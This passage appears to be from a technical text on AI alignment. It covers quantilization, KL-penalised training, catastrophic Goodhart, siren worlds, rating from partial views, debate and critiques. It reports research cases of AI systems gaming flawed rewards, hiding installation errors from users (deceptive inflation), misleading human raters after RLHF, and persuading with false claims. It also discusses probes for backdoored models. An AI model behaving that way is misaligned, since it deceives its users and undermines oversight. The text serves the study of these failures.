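Making many choices weakens the protection in two ways. First, a robot that quantilizes with q = 1% every day for a year has a 97% chance of carrying out at least one rigged plan, compared with 3.6% for a robot that draws from γ. The expected harm is still only 100 times as large if each day's harm adds to the total. Second, the increase can be far larger when harm builds up over several choices. Suppose some damage requires five particular moves in a row, each of which a person makes one time in 100. A person makes all five about once in 10 billion tries. If each move also makes up the top-rated 1% at its step, the quantilizer makes all five every time. Quantilizing once over whole sequences of moves would again make the damage at most 100 times as likely as it is with a person, but the robot would then benefit from selection only once per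 sequence.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much better a plan can be than its rating. Suppose half of the plans people carry out are overrated by 10 points and half are underrated by 10. The ratings are right on average, so the base distribution looks harmless, but the top-rated 1% may all be overrated. Carey proves that if there is a limit on how much worse a plan can be than its rating, but none on how much better, either taking the top-rated plan or imitating people has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

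Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using demonstrations by human players and a deliberately flawed score. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but scored for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot scored for leaning forward. The third was pinball, where a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as a fault. Systems trained to maximise the flawed score exploited it in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation, however, quantilizing gave a substantial gain only for the hopping robot, with q = 1%, and was somewhat worse in the other two games. The pinball result is more awkward for quantilizers, because the theoretical guarantee applied only in that game. The quantilizers there had only 380 demonstrations to learn from and could only approximate the distribution that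 the theorem describes.

Carey notes that Mishra and colleagues had independently arrived at the same idea in 2017 while working on planning with a learned world model, where each plan was scored by how well it was predicted to do. This setup is close to the bedroom robot's, though Mishra's group didn't analyse in much detail why the method worked.

Choosing q remains a matter of judgement. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilization to reinforcement learning, leaves open the question of when a system could set its own threshold as it learns. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that optimising less strongly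 restricts planning on every task, including harmless ones, and so loses too much performance for the safety it provides. In the bedroom without any rigged plans, that loss is the difference between 2.72 for the best of 10,000 and 1.88 for the quantilizer with q = 1%.

### Penalties for moving away from a base policy

Developers of language models commonly limit selection in a related way. They begin with a *base policy*, a model that gives a probability to each possible answer, and train it to earn more reward while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. In the bedroom's terms, the base policy is γ, and the robot looks for new probabilities π that maximise

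$$\sum_p \pi(p)\,R(p)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\gamma),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\gamma)=\sum_p \pi(p)\log\frac{\pi(p)}{\gamma(p)}.$$

KL is the divergence that measured selection pressure in the scaling-law experiments, here in units called nats, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution. Differentiating with respect to each π(p), with a constant μ to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives R(p) − λ[log(π(p)/γ(p)) + 1] + μ = 0. Rearranged, this is

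$$\pi(p)\;\propto\;\gamma(p)\,e^{R(p)/\lambda}.$$

The penalty thus reweights the base policy towards highly rated plans, and each extra rating point multiplies a plan's probability by the same factor. A plan with zero probability under γ still has zero probability after the reweighting.

A quantilizer uses only the order of the ratings and never multiplies a plan's probability by more than 1/q, whereas with the penalty the multiplier grows exponentially with the rating. If λ = 1, a plan rated 10 has a multiplier 22,026 times that of a plan rated 0. In the bedroom example, the robot then chooses a rigged plan 45% of the time, and the expected true value of its plan is −3.9. Doubling λ lowers the chance of a rigged plan to 1.1%, about the same as for the quantilizer, but the expected true value is only 0.38, and no other value of λ does noticeably better. The example is harsh on the penalty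 because a rating of 10 is seven standard deviations above average.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes this as the standard objective, whether the reward comes from human preferences or automatic correctness checks. It adds that many training algorithms only approximate the objective, so a real model may end up some way from the formula's solution. The penalty is also useful in planning. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that, when the number of actions is finite, alternately evaluating and improving a policy under such a penalty converges to the policy with the best penalised score. That policy can still be a bad one if the ratings are wrong.

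### When errors have heavy tails

In the example, rigged plans are never rated above 10, but if rating errors can be arbitrarily large, the penalty may fail altogether. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for *heavy-tailed* ratings, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance that a random plan is rated above t is 1/t³, so about one plan in a billion is rated above 1,000. If the robot chooses one of these plans 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the average rating rises by about 15, and the divergence from the base policy is only about 0.15 nats. If it instead spends 0.01% of the time on plans rated above 100,000, the average rating again rises by about 15, but the divergence drops to 0.0024 nats. By choosing even higher-rated plans even less often, the robot can reach any average rating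 with almost no penalty. If those ratings are high because of errors, the average true value hardly moves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Normally distributed ratings have light tails, so a divergence of 0.0024 nats could raise the bedroom's average rating by no more than 0.1.

Satisficing has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that raising the bar has much the same effect as the strict selection that El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied. If independent errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the chosen plan ends up no better than average as the bar rises. If the errors are light-tailed enough and true values have no upper limit, the plan keeps getting better. A quantilizer with a very small q behaves like a satisficer with a very high bar, so heavy tails can eliminate its gains too, but its upper limit on harm still holds.

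These results show that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow, so true value could grow too. They think failure is more likely if developers set a fixed cap on the divergence. The system then gains most by making its rare, overrated actions more extreme, and it can stay within the cap by letting the quality of its other answers drop.

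They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with each of two reward models, and 16,000 strings written by a language model with the larger one. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that would score as high as possible. Using the best result 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so it wasn't worth exploiting. But they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and reward models trained in other ways may have heavier tails.

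Light tails don't explain everything, because the gold scores in the scaling-law experiments fell anyway. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the true value, whereas their positive results assume that errors don't. When errors do depend on the true value, even normally distributed ones can do harm, as in the simulations by Gui and colleagues.

The owner's ratings cannot have heavy tails because they run only from 0 to 10. Kwa and colleagues suggest bounded ratings as one fix, but these have a drawback where real outcomes vary enormously. In their example, a system that trades shares has a maximum and minimum reward, so it has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

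### A base policy learned from people

Both the quantilizer and the penalty depend on a trusted base, which in practice is usually a model that imitates people imperfectly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that these imperfections undermine the penalty in unfamiliar situations, however much training data the imitator has.

Suppose no trusted person would ever block a fire exit, but the imitator, because of its uncertainty, gives this a probability of one in 1,000. A robot that blocks the exit one time in 1,000 then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the trusted person. A small penalty therefore shows that the robot is close to the imitator, but may not show how close it is to the person.

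The gap is largest in new situations. For any hypothesis about how a trusted person behaves, there is a twin hypothesis in which the person behaves the same way until some event happens for the first time, then does whatever earns the most reward. No data can tell the two apart until the event happens. Cohen and colleagues model an ideal Bayesian imitator that prefers simpler hypotheses and halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit it takes to describe. If the twin needs 20 more bits, it keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent can then wait for the event and start maximising reward while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays within 20 bits, or about 14 nats, no matter how long it continues. With more training data, the simplest events that haven't happened yet take more bits to describe, but this number grows extremely slowly. The extra bits also have to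 cover a quantity that depends on the agent's whole history and is hard to estimate, so the theorem doesn't give a safe limit on the divergence for a real system.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an openly available language model, playing both teacher and student in a chat. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, with a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a reliable source of reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, silence added almost no divergence, because the base model now gave further empty messages a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time.

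With a budget of 10 nats, a trained model can adopt a behaviour that the base model shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They conclude that the trained teacher was probably further from real people than from the model imitating them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. With the same total budget, longer conversations did not make the silence rarer, and at 20 nats they made it more frequent. A small divergence per word can be misleading because one early switch in behaviour can decide the rest of the conversation. The experiment supports the claim that training can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. The theorem also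 relies on the most rewarding behaviours of an advanced system being simple, which the experiment does not test.

One proposal is a more cautious imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the trusted person that is still reasonably likely and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If two hypotheses put the chance of moving a box at 0.6 and 0.4, and the chance of leaving it at 0.4 and 0.6, the imitator gives each action 0.4 and asks for help the remaining 0.2 of the time. As long as the hypotheses it keeps include the true one, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An AI that stays close to this imitator is then at least as close to the person, and the imitator gives zero probability to anything the person would never do.

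In theory, the requests for help become rare over time. But Cohen and colleagues have no experiments to report, because an exact version would take far too much computation and nobody has a good approximation. They suggest that a group of models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out the hypothesis that matters. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far a system can surpass people.

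## What raters miss in a forecast, and what help changes

Even when the search for plans is limited, a person still has to judge a forecast. Whether she spots a bad plan depends on what the forecast can fail to show her and whether she has help examining it.

### Futures that pass every inspection

Imagine a highly capable AI that wants to do harm but has almost no means of doing it. People ask it to design possible futures and submit each for inspection, along with the steps that would bring it about. They have made sure that it follows this procedure honestly and that the steps will produce exactly the future they approve, so there is no forecast error. The AI controls only which futures it submits.

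The people judge each future by their *inspection criteria*. These include their values and every way they have of examining a future: the places they check, the statistics they ask for, the follow-up questions they think of, and the tricks they use to find out what is really going on. These criteria are far simpler than a whole future with billions of people in it. The AI can therefore design a *siren world*, a future that meets every criterion but contains as much suffering as will fit in the parts the criteria don't cover.

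A siren world might not be obviously appealing. It might look strange and slightly frightening at first, but hint at something worth understanding. An inspector who looks further finds a good answer to each of her doubts, and finds that the future fits ideas about a worthwhile life that she had never managed to put into words. The longer she looks, the better she seems to understand her own values, so more time for inspection only makes her more certain that this future is good.

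The hostile AI serves only to make it plausible that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a procedure that ranks all possible futures by how well they do on inspection will put some siren worlds near the top, even if nobody designed them.

The same procedure favours *marketing worlds*, which contain no deliberately hidden evil but are optimised entirely to pass inspection. Suppose two powerful AIs compete for the highest score on a measure of happiness they both know. One looks after happy people who live as they please. The other controls human-like puppets that can display any feeling at any moment. The puppets will probably score higher, because happy people spend most of their time on things other than showing an observer that they are happy.

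Adding checks adds to the inspection criteria, and the winner is still the future that does best on all of them together. If the inspectors read a summary of each future, run an automatic audit on those with good summaries, and look in person at those that pass, the criteria consist of the summary, the audit and the personal look. A rule that every design must be open, so that inspectors can see whether the inhabitants are puppets, also becomes one of the criteria.

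The argument is strongest for an unlimited search, but a good check can help a lot in a limited one. In the earlier example, one plan in 10,000 was rigged, and the robot did best by comparing about 200 plans, for an expected true value of 1.7. Suppose a new check catches nine out of ten rigged plans and never rejects an ordinary one. The robot can now compare about 1,500 plans, for an expected value of 2.2. Comparing 10,000 plans yields 1.5 instead of −5.3, but comparing 100,000 yields −5.2. The check therefore lets the robot compare about ten times as many plans before the expected value falls that low, provided that the robot doesn't learn to propose the kind of plan that the check misses.

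### Whether good futures outnumber deceptive ones

It seems easier to be happy than to be miserable while perfectly faking happiness. A siren world must contain both suffering and the machinery to hide it, so there should be fewer siren worlds than good ones. Someone who picks at random from the futures that look good would then probably get a good one.

But a large majority of good futures doesn't help much if the top-rated future is chosen. Suppose a million good futures have normally distributed ratings with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Another hundred futures are deceptive, and because everything in them goes into looking good, their ratings have a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation.

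| How the future is chosen | Chance that it is deceptive |
|---|---|
| At random from all of them | 0.01% |
| At random from those rated above 2 | 0.4% |
| At random from those rated above 3 | 6% |
| At random from those rated above 4 | 61% |
| The top-rated one | over 99.9% |

The result depends heavily on how much deception adds to the rating. If the deceptive futures have a mean rating of 1 instead of 4, the top-rated future is deceptive less than 1% of the time. So the disagreement is about whether looking good and being good compete for the same resources. Sometimes the same things cause both. A future selected only for having few unwanted pregnancies would probably also have little sexually transmitted disease, because the same habits reduce both. But the puppets score higher than the happy people because the measure rewards constant display, which takes time away from living.

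Deceptive futures may also be common. Small mistakes in building a powerful AI are more likely than no mistakes, and an AI with a small mistake in its goals might produce a future that looks right to its builders but isn't. If most realistic futures with a powerful AI contain such a mistake, picking at random from the ones raters find acceptable doesn't protect against it either.

The problem can arise without a search through all possible futures, which is impossible because no computer can simulate even one in full. A system built to propose whatever its raters will like best poses the same problem, and it may hide something terrible only because the rest couldn't look so good without it. The most hopeful reply seems to be that the search need not be more powerful than the people or systems that evaluate its results, which is the reason for giving raters help.

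### Rating from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise version of a milder problem, in which a rater sees only part of what an AI does. It studies *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a system against a reward model.

Let s be a course of events and G(s) its true value. The rater sees only some of it, o(s), such as a log file. From this she forms a belief B about what might have happened, and rates s by the average value of the possibilities:

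$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

In the bedroom example, this is the score given by an owner who notices everything in the picture and guesses what lies outside it. Her score can be too high or too low. The *overestimation error* E⁺(s) is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* E⁻(s) is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. For a way of behaving π, write J(π) for the average true value it produces, J_obs(π) for the average value as the rater sees it, and Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for the average errors.

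Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing π with a better way of behaving, π*:

- *Deceptive inflation*: π looks better than π* and makes the rater overestimate more. In symbols, J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*) and Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π*).
- *Overjustification*: π is truly worse than π* and makes the rater underestimate less, so that J(π) < J(π*) and Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π*). A doctoral student overjustifies by spending the whole of a weekly meeting on proof of last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next week.

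They prove that when training on such ratings goes wrong, at least one of these must occur. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The reason is simple. For any behaviour, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, so averaging gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

Let π* be a behaviour that is best but doesn't look best, and let π be one that looks best but isn't. Then π has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so J_obs − J is larger for π. Since this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, π must have more overestimation or less underestimation than π*. If it has more overestimation, it counts as deceptive inflation, and if it has less underestimation, it counts as overjustification.

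In one of their examples, an AI agent installs a graphics driver for a user and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off. A hidden failure loses 6 points because the user would dislike it slightly more than an open one. She sees only the log. If the log shows the driver was installed and doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped after the driver or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure.

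Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time, and the user thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. The user then values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. If the agent stops after the driver, it always produces a silent log. If it tries the installation with errors hidden, it gets 11 points half the time and a silent log the other half, so the user values this plan at (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. The other columns of the table cover a harder installation that works one time in ten, and a user who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

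| What the agent does after the driver | True value (works 50% of the time) | As the user sees it (50% suspicion) | True value (works 10% of the time) | As the user sees it (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the easier installation, the agent learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. A more suspicious user would prevent this. If she thinks silence hides a failure more than five times in six, trying openly looks best to her, and it is the right choice. With the harder installation, the agent should stop. But stopping looks like a cover-up to a user that suspicious, so the agent learns to make an open attempt that will probably fail, which is overjustification. Less suspicion wouldn't fix this. A hidden attempt produces the same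 log as stopping when it fails and a success message when it works, so it looks better than stopping at any level of suspicion, and the agent never learns to stop.

In simulated training runs, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them at the level of suspicion that the theory predicted. The model assumes, generously, that the rater weighs the possibilities consistently. It also assumes that she doesn't know how the agent behaves. An ideal reasoner who did know would not be misled on average, so a user who finds out about the hidden errors can recover part of the loss.

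The example uses a record of past events. Lang and colleagues also assume that the agent influences what the rater sees only through what happens, which leaves out cases where the AI itself reports the outcome, as it does in a forecast. A planner that learned to influence its own forecasts would have more ways to mislead than the installing agent, which had to act in the world to change the log.

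### Experiments with human raters

The theory leaves open how easily real people are misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a language model's work before and after the model was trained to win human approval. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronics judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the raters saw output on 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which was which.

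For the questions, the training used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, it used a stand-in for a hurried rater that approved any program passing the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
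| Questions, reward specific to the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. The raters put in about as much effort after training as before. They used their full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

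The raters' comments help to explain the numbers. The trained model invented authoritative-sounding statistics and argued consistently for one answer, while the untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up choosing the other. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first test. In the terms of the bedroom example, the raters' mistakes were judgement errors, because they could check the passage and the program.

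The cause is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They found that the code cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was never given the passage. So the model couldn't learn to be right, and its reward didn't depend on being right. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, the model being trained learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

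Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model with room for them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so that pattern had depended on more than the missing text. They fixed only this one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the task descriptions for the programs were cut off. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's group replied that limited information was part of the design.

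The approval figures still show that people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model. But the critique changes what we can conclude from them about training in general, because a system that can find the right answer, and whose reward depends on it, can earn more reward by learning to be right than by learning to persuade. Chandna and colleagues think the risk is plausible for future models but that the measured effect was inflated. The case they criticise may still matter for forecasts, because a planner often can't make the outcome good but can always make the predicted outcome look better. The models had only 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

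In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied something closer to rating forecasts. They had 248 people work with an agent based on GPT-3.5 on six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card debt, booking a repair and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Half of the plans were flawed. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, supervise its execution (approving, correcting or replacing each action), do both or do neither. At the planning stage, they also said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. This trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan that experts had given full marks, or distrusted a plan that had not received full marks.

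Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution, which improved the agent's performance. But it didn't make their trust better calibrated, and a likely reason is that plausible plans misled them into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Participants who got involved also found the work more demanding and felt less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse. Nobody had selected or trained these plans to win approval, so the result is a baseline for how raters perform without that pressure. The participants also read a list of steps and had to imagine the outcome themselves. A forecast would spare them this, but they would then have to trust the world model's prediction.

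A planner might add arguments to its forecast, and the evidence on arguments is less comforting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to prepare and competed for bonuses. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

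The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to the human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since received coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's impression that the other side had lied or made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

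These conversations were about political opinions, where there is no correct rating to compare with, and the AI had instructions to persuade. Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that doesn't help a rater who has to approve a plan the same day. In rating plans too, a reader's sense of having been well informed is a poor guide to whether she was, and long explanations from the planner may raise its ratings whether or not they are true.

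### Critiques

The simplest help is a second AI that looks for faults in every forecast and writes a short *critique*, which the rater reads before giving a score. For plan D in the bedroom, the critique would only have to point out that the furniture in the picture blocks the fire exit, which the owner can confirm by looking again. Correcting a judgement error this way takes little effort because checking a reported fault is much easier than finding one.

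Plan B is harder, because the critic has to know or suspect something that isn't in the picture. It could point out that the forecast doesn't show the space under the bed, and the owner could ask for another view. Plan C is harder still, because a critic that relies on the same world model as the planner will also predict that the crates stay up. A critic with a different source of information, such as a record of past stacks that fell, might help.

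Critiques can also mislead. Suppose the owner has accepted correct objections to plans B, C and D, so that their ratings match their true values of 3, 1 and 4. A convincing but false objection to plan A then lowers its rating from 7 to 3. Plan D now has the highest rating, so the robot carries it out and blocks the fire exit. Training the critic on the owner's approval of its critiques would recreate the original problem, with critiques in place of pictures. It would be better to reward the critic for objections that prove correct when checked, though this works only for objections that somebody can check.

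Researchers have studied helping raters with AI-written critiques since at least 2022, and have also studied AI-written test cases and help in splitting a task into parts. Wen and colleagues reviewed this work and noted that the 2022 study of critiques tested its method on subtle, misleading errors, but most of the studies did not. Help that works on ordinary mistakes may not work on a trained model's mistakes, because the trained model in their own experiment made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first.

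### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, which gives the critic an opponent. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question, taking turns to make short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. Both systems are trained to win.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska, the other Bali. If the debate stopped there, the judge might choose Bali because she likes warm weather. The first system then objects that Bali is impossible because her passport won't arrive in time, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Now the judge only has to decide whether an express passport takes two weeks and whether she has two weeks, instead of comparing two whole holidays. She doesn't need to have thought of passports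 herself. If the reply were false, the first system could point that out and win.

The hope behind debate is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. If so, the best strategy for both systems is to be honest, since an opponent would expose anything else. Irving and his co-authors drew an analogy with the theory of computation. A judge who can do only quick checks and hears one side can settle questions whose answers have a short proof. If the judge instead hears two opponents who play perfectly, it can settle a much larger class of questions, including who would win certain games with long sequences of moves. Real debaters do not play perfectly, and real judges make mistakes that the judge in the theory doesn't.

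In a debate about the bedroom, one system would defend plan A and another plan B. Plan B's picture is more attractive, but the defender of plan A can ask the judge to look under the bed. Whether this works depends on what the judge can check at the end. The judge can settle a dispute about a holiday by calling the passport office, but a dispute about a forecast may come down to a claim about the future, such as whether the crates will stay up. Neither side can prove such a claim before the robot acts, and if both rely on the same faulty world model, neither will point out the error.

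Some of the evidence on debate with people comes from the same reading task that Wen and colleagues used. In a 2024 experiment, Khan and colleagues had AI debaters argue for opposite answers before judges who couldn't read the whole story, and more persuasive debaters led the judges to more truthful answers. Wen's group reused human judgements from that work to train one of their reward models. According to Chandna and colleagues, the debate judges had several sources of information, while the reward model saw only the question, the two options and a single argument. In Wen's experiment, which had no opposing debater, persuasiveness replaced truth instead of accompanying it. The missing opponent may not be the only reason, because the experiments also differed in the cut passages and other aspects of training.

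The persuasion results suggest how a debate could fail. If a judge is swayed by the number of claims and can't tell true ones from false, a debater might win by making more claims than its opponent has room to refute. Giving both sides the same word limit would be a sensible precaution, since limiting the AI's length and speed removed its lead over expert humans. But it wouldn't help the judge spot falsehoods, and even the restricted AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test a debate, however, so their persuaders had no opponent to expose a false claim.

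Two other kinds of help look weak. Earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues has not found that telling people a message comes from an AI makes it less persuasive. Knowledge of the subject helped a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th.

### Asking the forecast questions

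Besides hearing what a critic points out, the rater could ask questions. Suppose the owner looks at plan B's picture and asks what is under the bed. If the robot's world model predicts a heap of clothes there and the robot answers truthfully, the display error disappears. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters ask such questions to bring a rater with a partial view closer to one who sees everything.

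Training a system to answer such questions truthfully is difficult. Suppose the owner trains the robot on cases where she has looked under the bed herself. One robot learns to report what its world model predicts, and another learns to report what the owner would believe after looking at everything she can see. Both give the same answers in every case she can check, so training on those cases doesn't favor either one. They differ only in the cases where she is wrong, which are the ones where she needs the robot's answer. Christiano and his colleagues described this problem in 2021 as *eliciting latent knowledge*, and Lang and colleagues regard it as unsolved. The problem is harder if the world model represents the room in terms that have no human equivalent, because someone then has to translate the answer as well as obtain it.

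An alternative is to read the answer from the system's internal states with a *probe*, a small model trained to recognise some property of them. Earlier researchers had used one to detect when a deliberately corrupted model wrote flawed programs, and it was almost perfect (99.3% on a measure where 50% is chance). Wen and colleagues improved the method and applied it to their own trained model, where it did little better than guessing. The corrupted model had learned to behave differently when given a signal, which leaves a clear trace. A model that has drifted towards writing convincing programs may not represent the flawed ones as wrong, in which case a probe has nothing to detect.

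### Correcting for what the rater can't see

Developers can also correct the ratings afterwards, without changing how the rater judges. In the installation example, they would need to know how likely she thinks a hidden failure is when the log shows no errors. They could then work out what values would lead a person with those beliefs to give her ratings, and train on those values instead of the ratings.

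Lang and colleagues tested corrected training in four simulated cases, the two in the table above and two in which an agent installs a different package. Ordinary training didn't find the best behaviour in any of them, while corrected training found it in all but the one where the installation works half the time. In that case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off the error messages. The user values both kinds of success equally, but a reward that strongly favours success with the errors hidden fits the ratings just as well. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't determine the reward there either.

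When the ratings are enough to determine the rater's values, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. But in the simulation, the developers knew exactly what the rater believed. Real people differ from one another, and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer, let alone of a future. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about, or combining many easy ratings made from a partial view with a few more laborious ones made from a full view. For the bedroom, the owner could usually rate pictures and occasionally walk around the finished room to see how much the pictures misled her.

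## Training a reward model on imagined outcomes

In some systems, people rate only predicted outcomes. Developers record how an environment behaves and train a world model on the recordings. People rate clips that the world model generates, and developers train a reward model on those ratings. A planner then searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. This way, a robot can learn that falling is bad without having to fall.

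### Asking about behaviour that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). It is meant for tasks where nobody has written down a reward, the dangerous situations aren't known in advance, and the user should be asked as few questions as possible.

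The developers first let a system act at random and record what happens. From the recordings they train a generative model, which gives any clip τ (a sequence of situations and actions) a probability p(τ). This is the probability of the starting situation multiplied by the probability of each step that follows. ReQueST then searches for clips that are worth asking about by maximising

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

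where J measures how much a label for the clip is likely to teach the reward model. A high λ keeps the clips realistic, while a low λ allows strange clips if they are informative. The method generates one clip for each of four versions of J:

- *Uncertainty*: the reward model is a group of neural networks, and these clips make the networks disagree as much as possible.
- *High reward*: these clips have the highest predicted reward, so the user can check whether they deserve it.
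- *Low reward*: these clips have the lowest predicted reward, and they add examples of danger that would otherwise be rare.
- *Novelty*: these clips are as far as possible from the ones the user has already labelled.

The user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe, the networks train on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The developers assign a fixed value to each label. In a navigation task, the values were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, so a place with an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe had a predicted reward of −1.2. In a car-racing game, the values were 10, 0 and −1 because the researchers did not want an overcautious driver. With these values, the same chances would give a predicted reward of 7.8.

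After the labelling, the system acts by *model predictive control*. It uses the world model to find the action sequence with the highest predicted reward, carries out the start of that sequence, then plans again from its new state.

The high-reward clips guard against Goodhart's law. Once the system is running, its planner will look for whatever the reward model scores highest, even if the score is wrong. ReQueST runs much the same search beforehand and shows the user the results. If the user gives a top-scoring clip a poor label, the next version of the reward model scores that kind of clip lower, and the next search has to find something else. Random clips would mostly correct the reward model in situations the planner never reaches.

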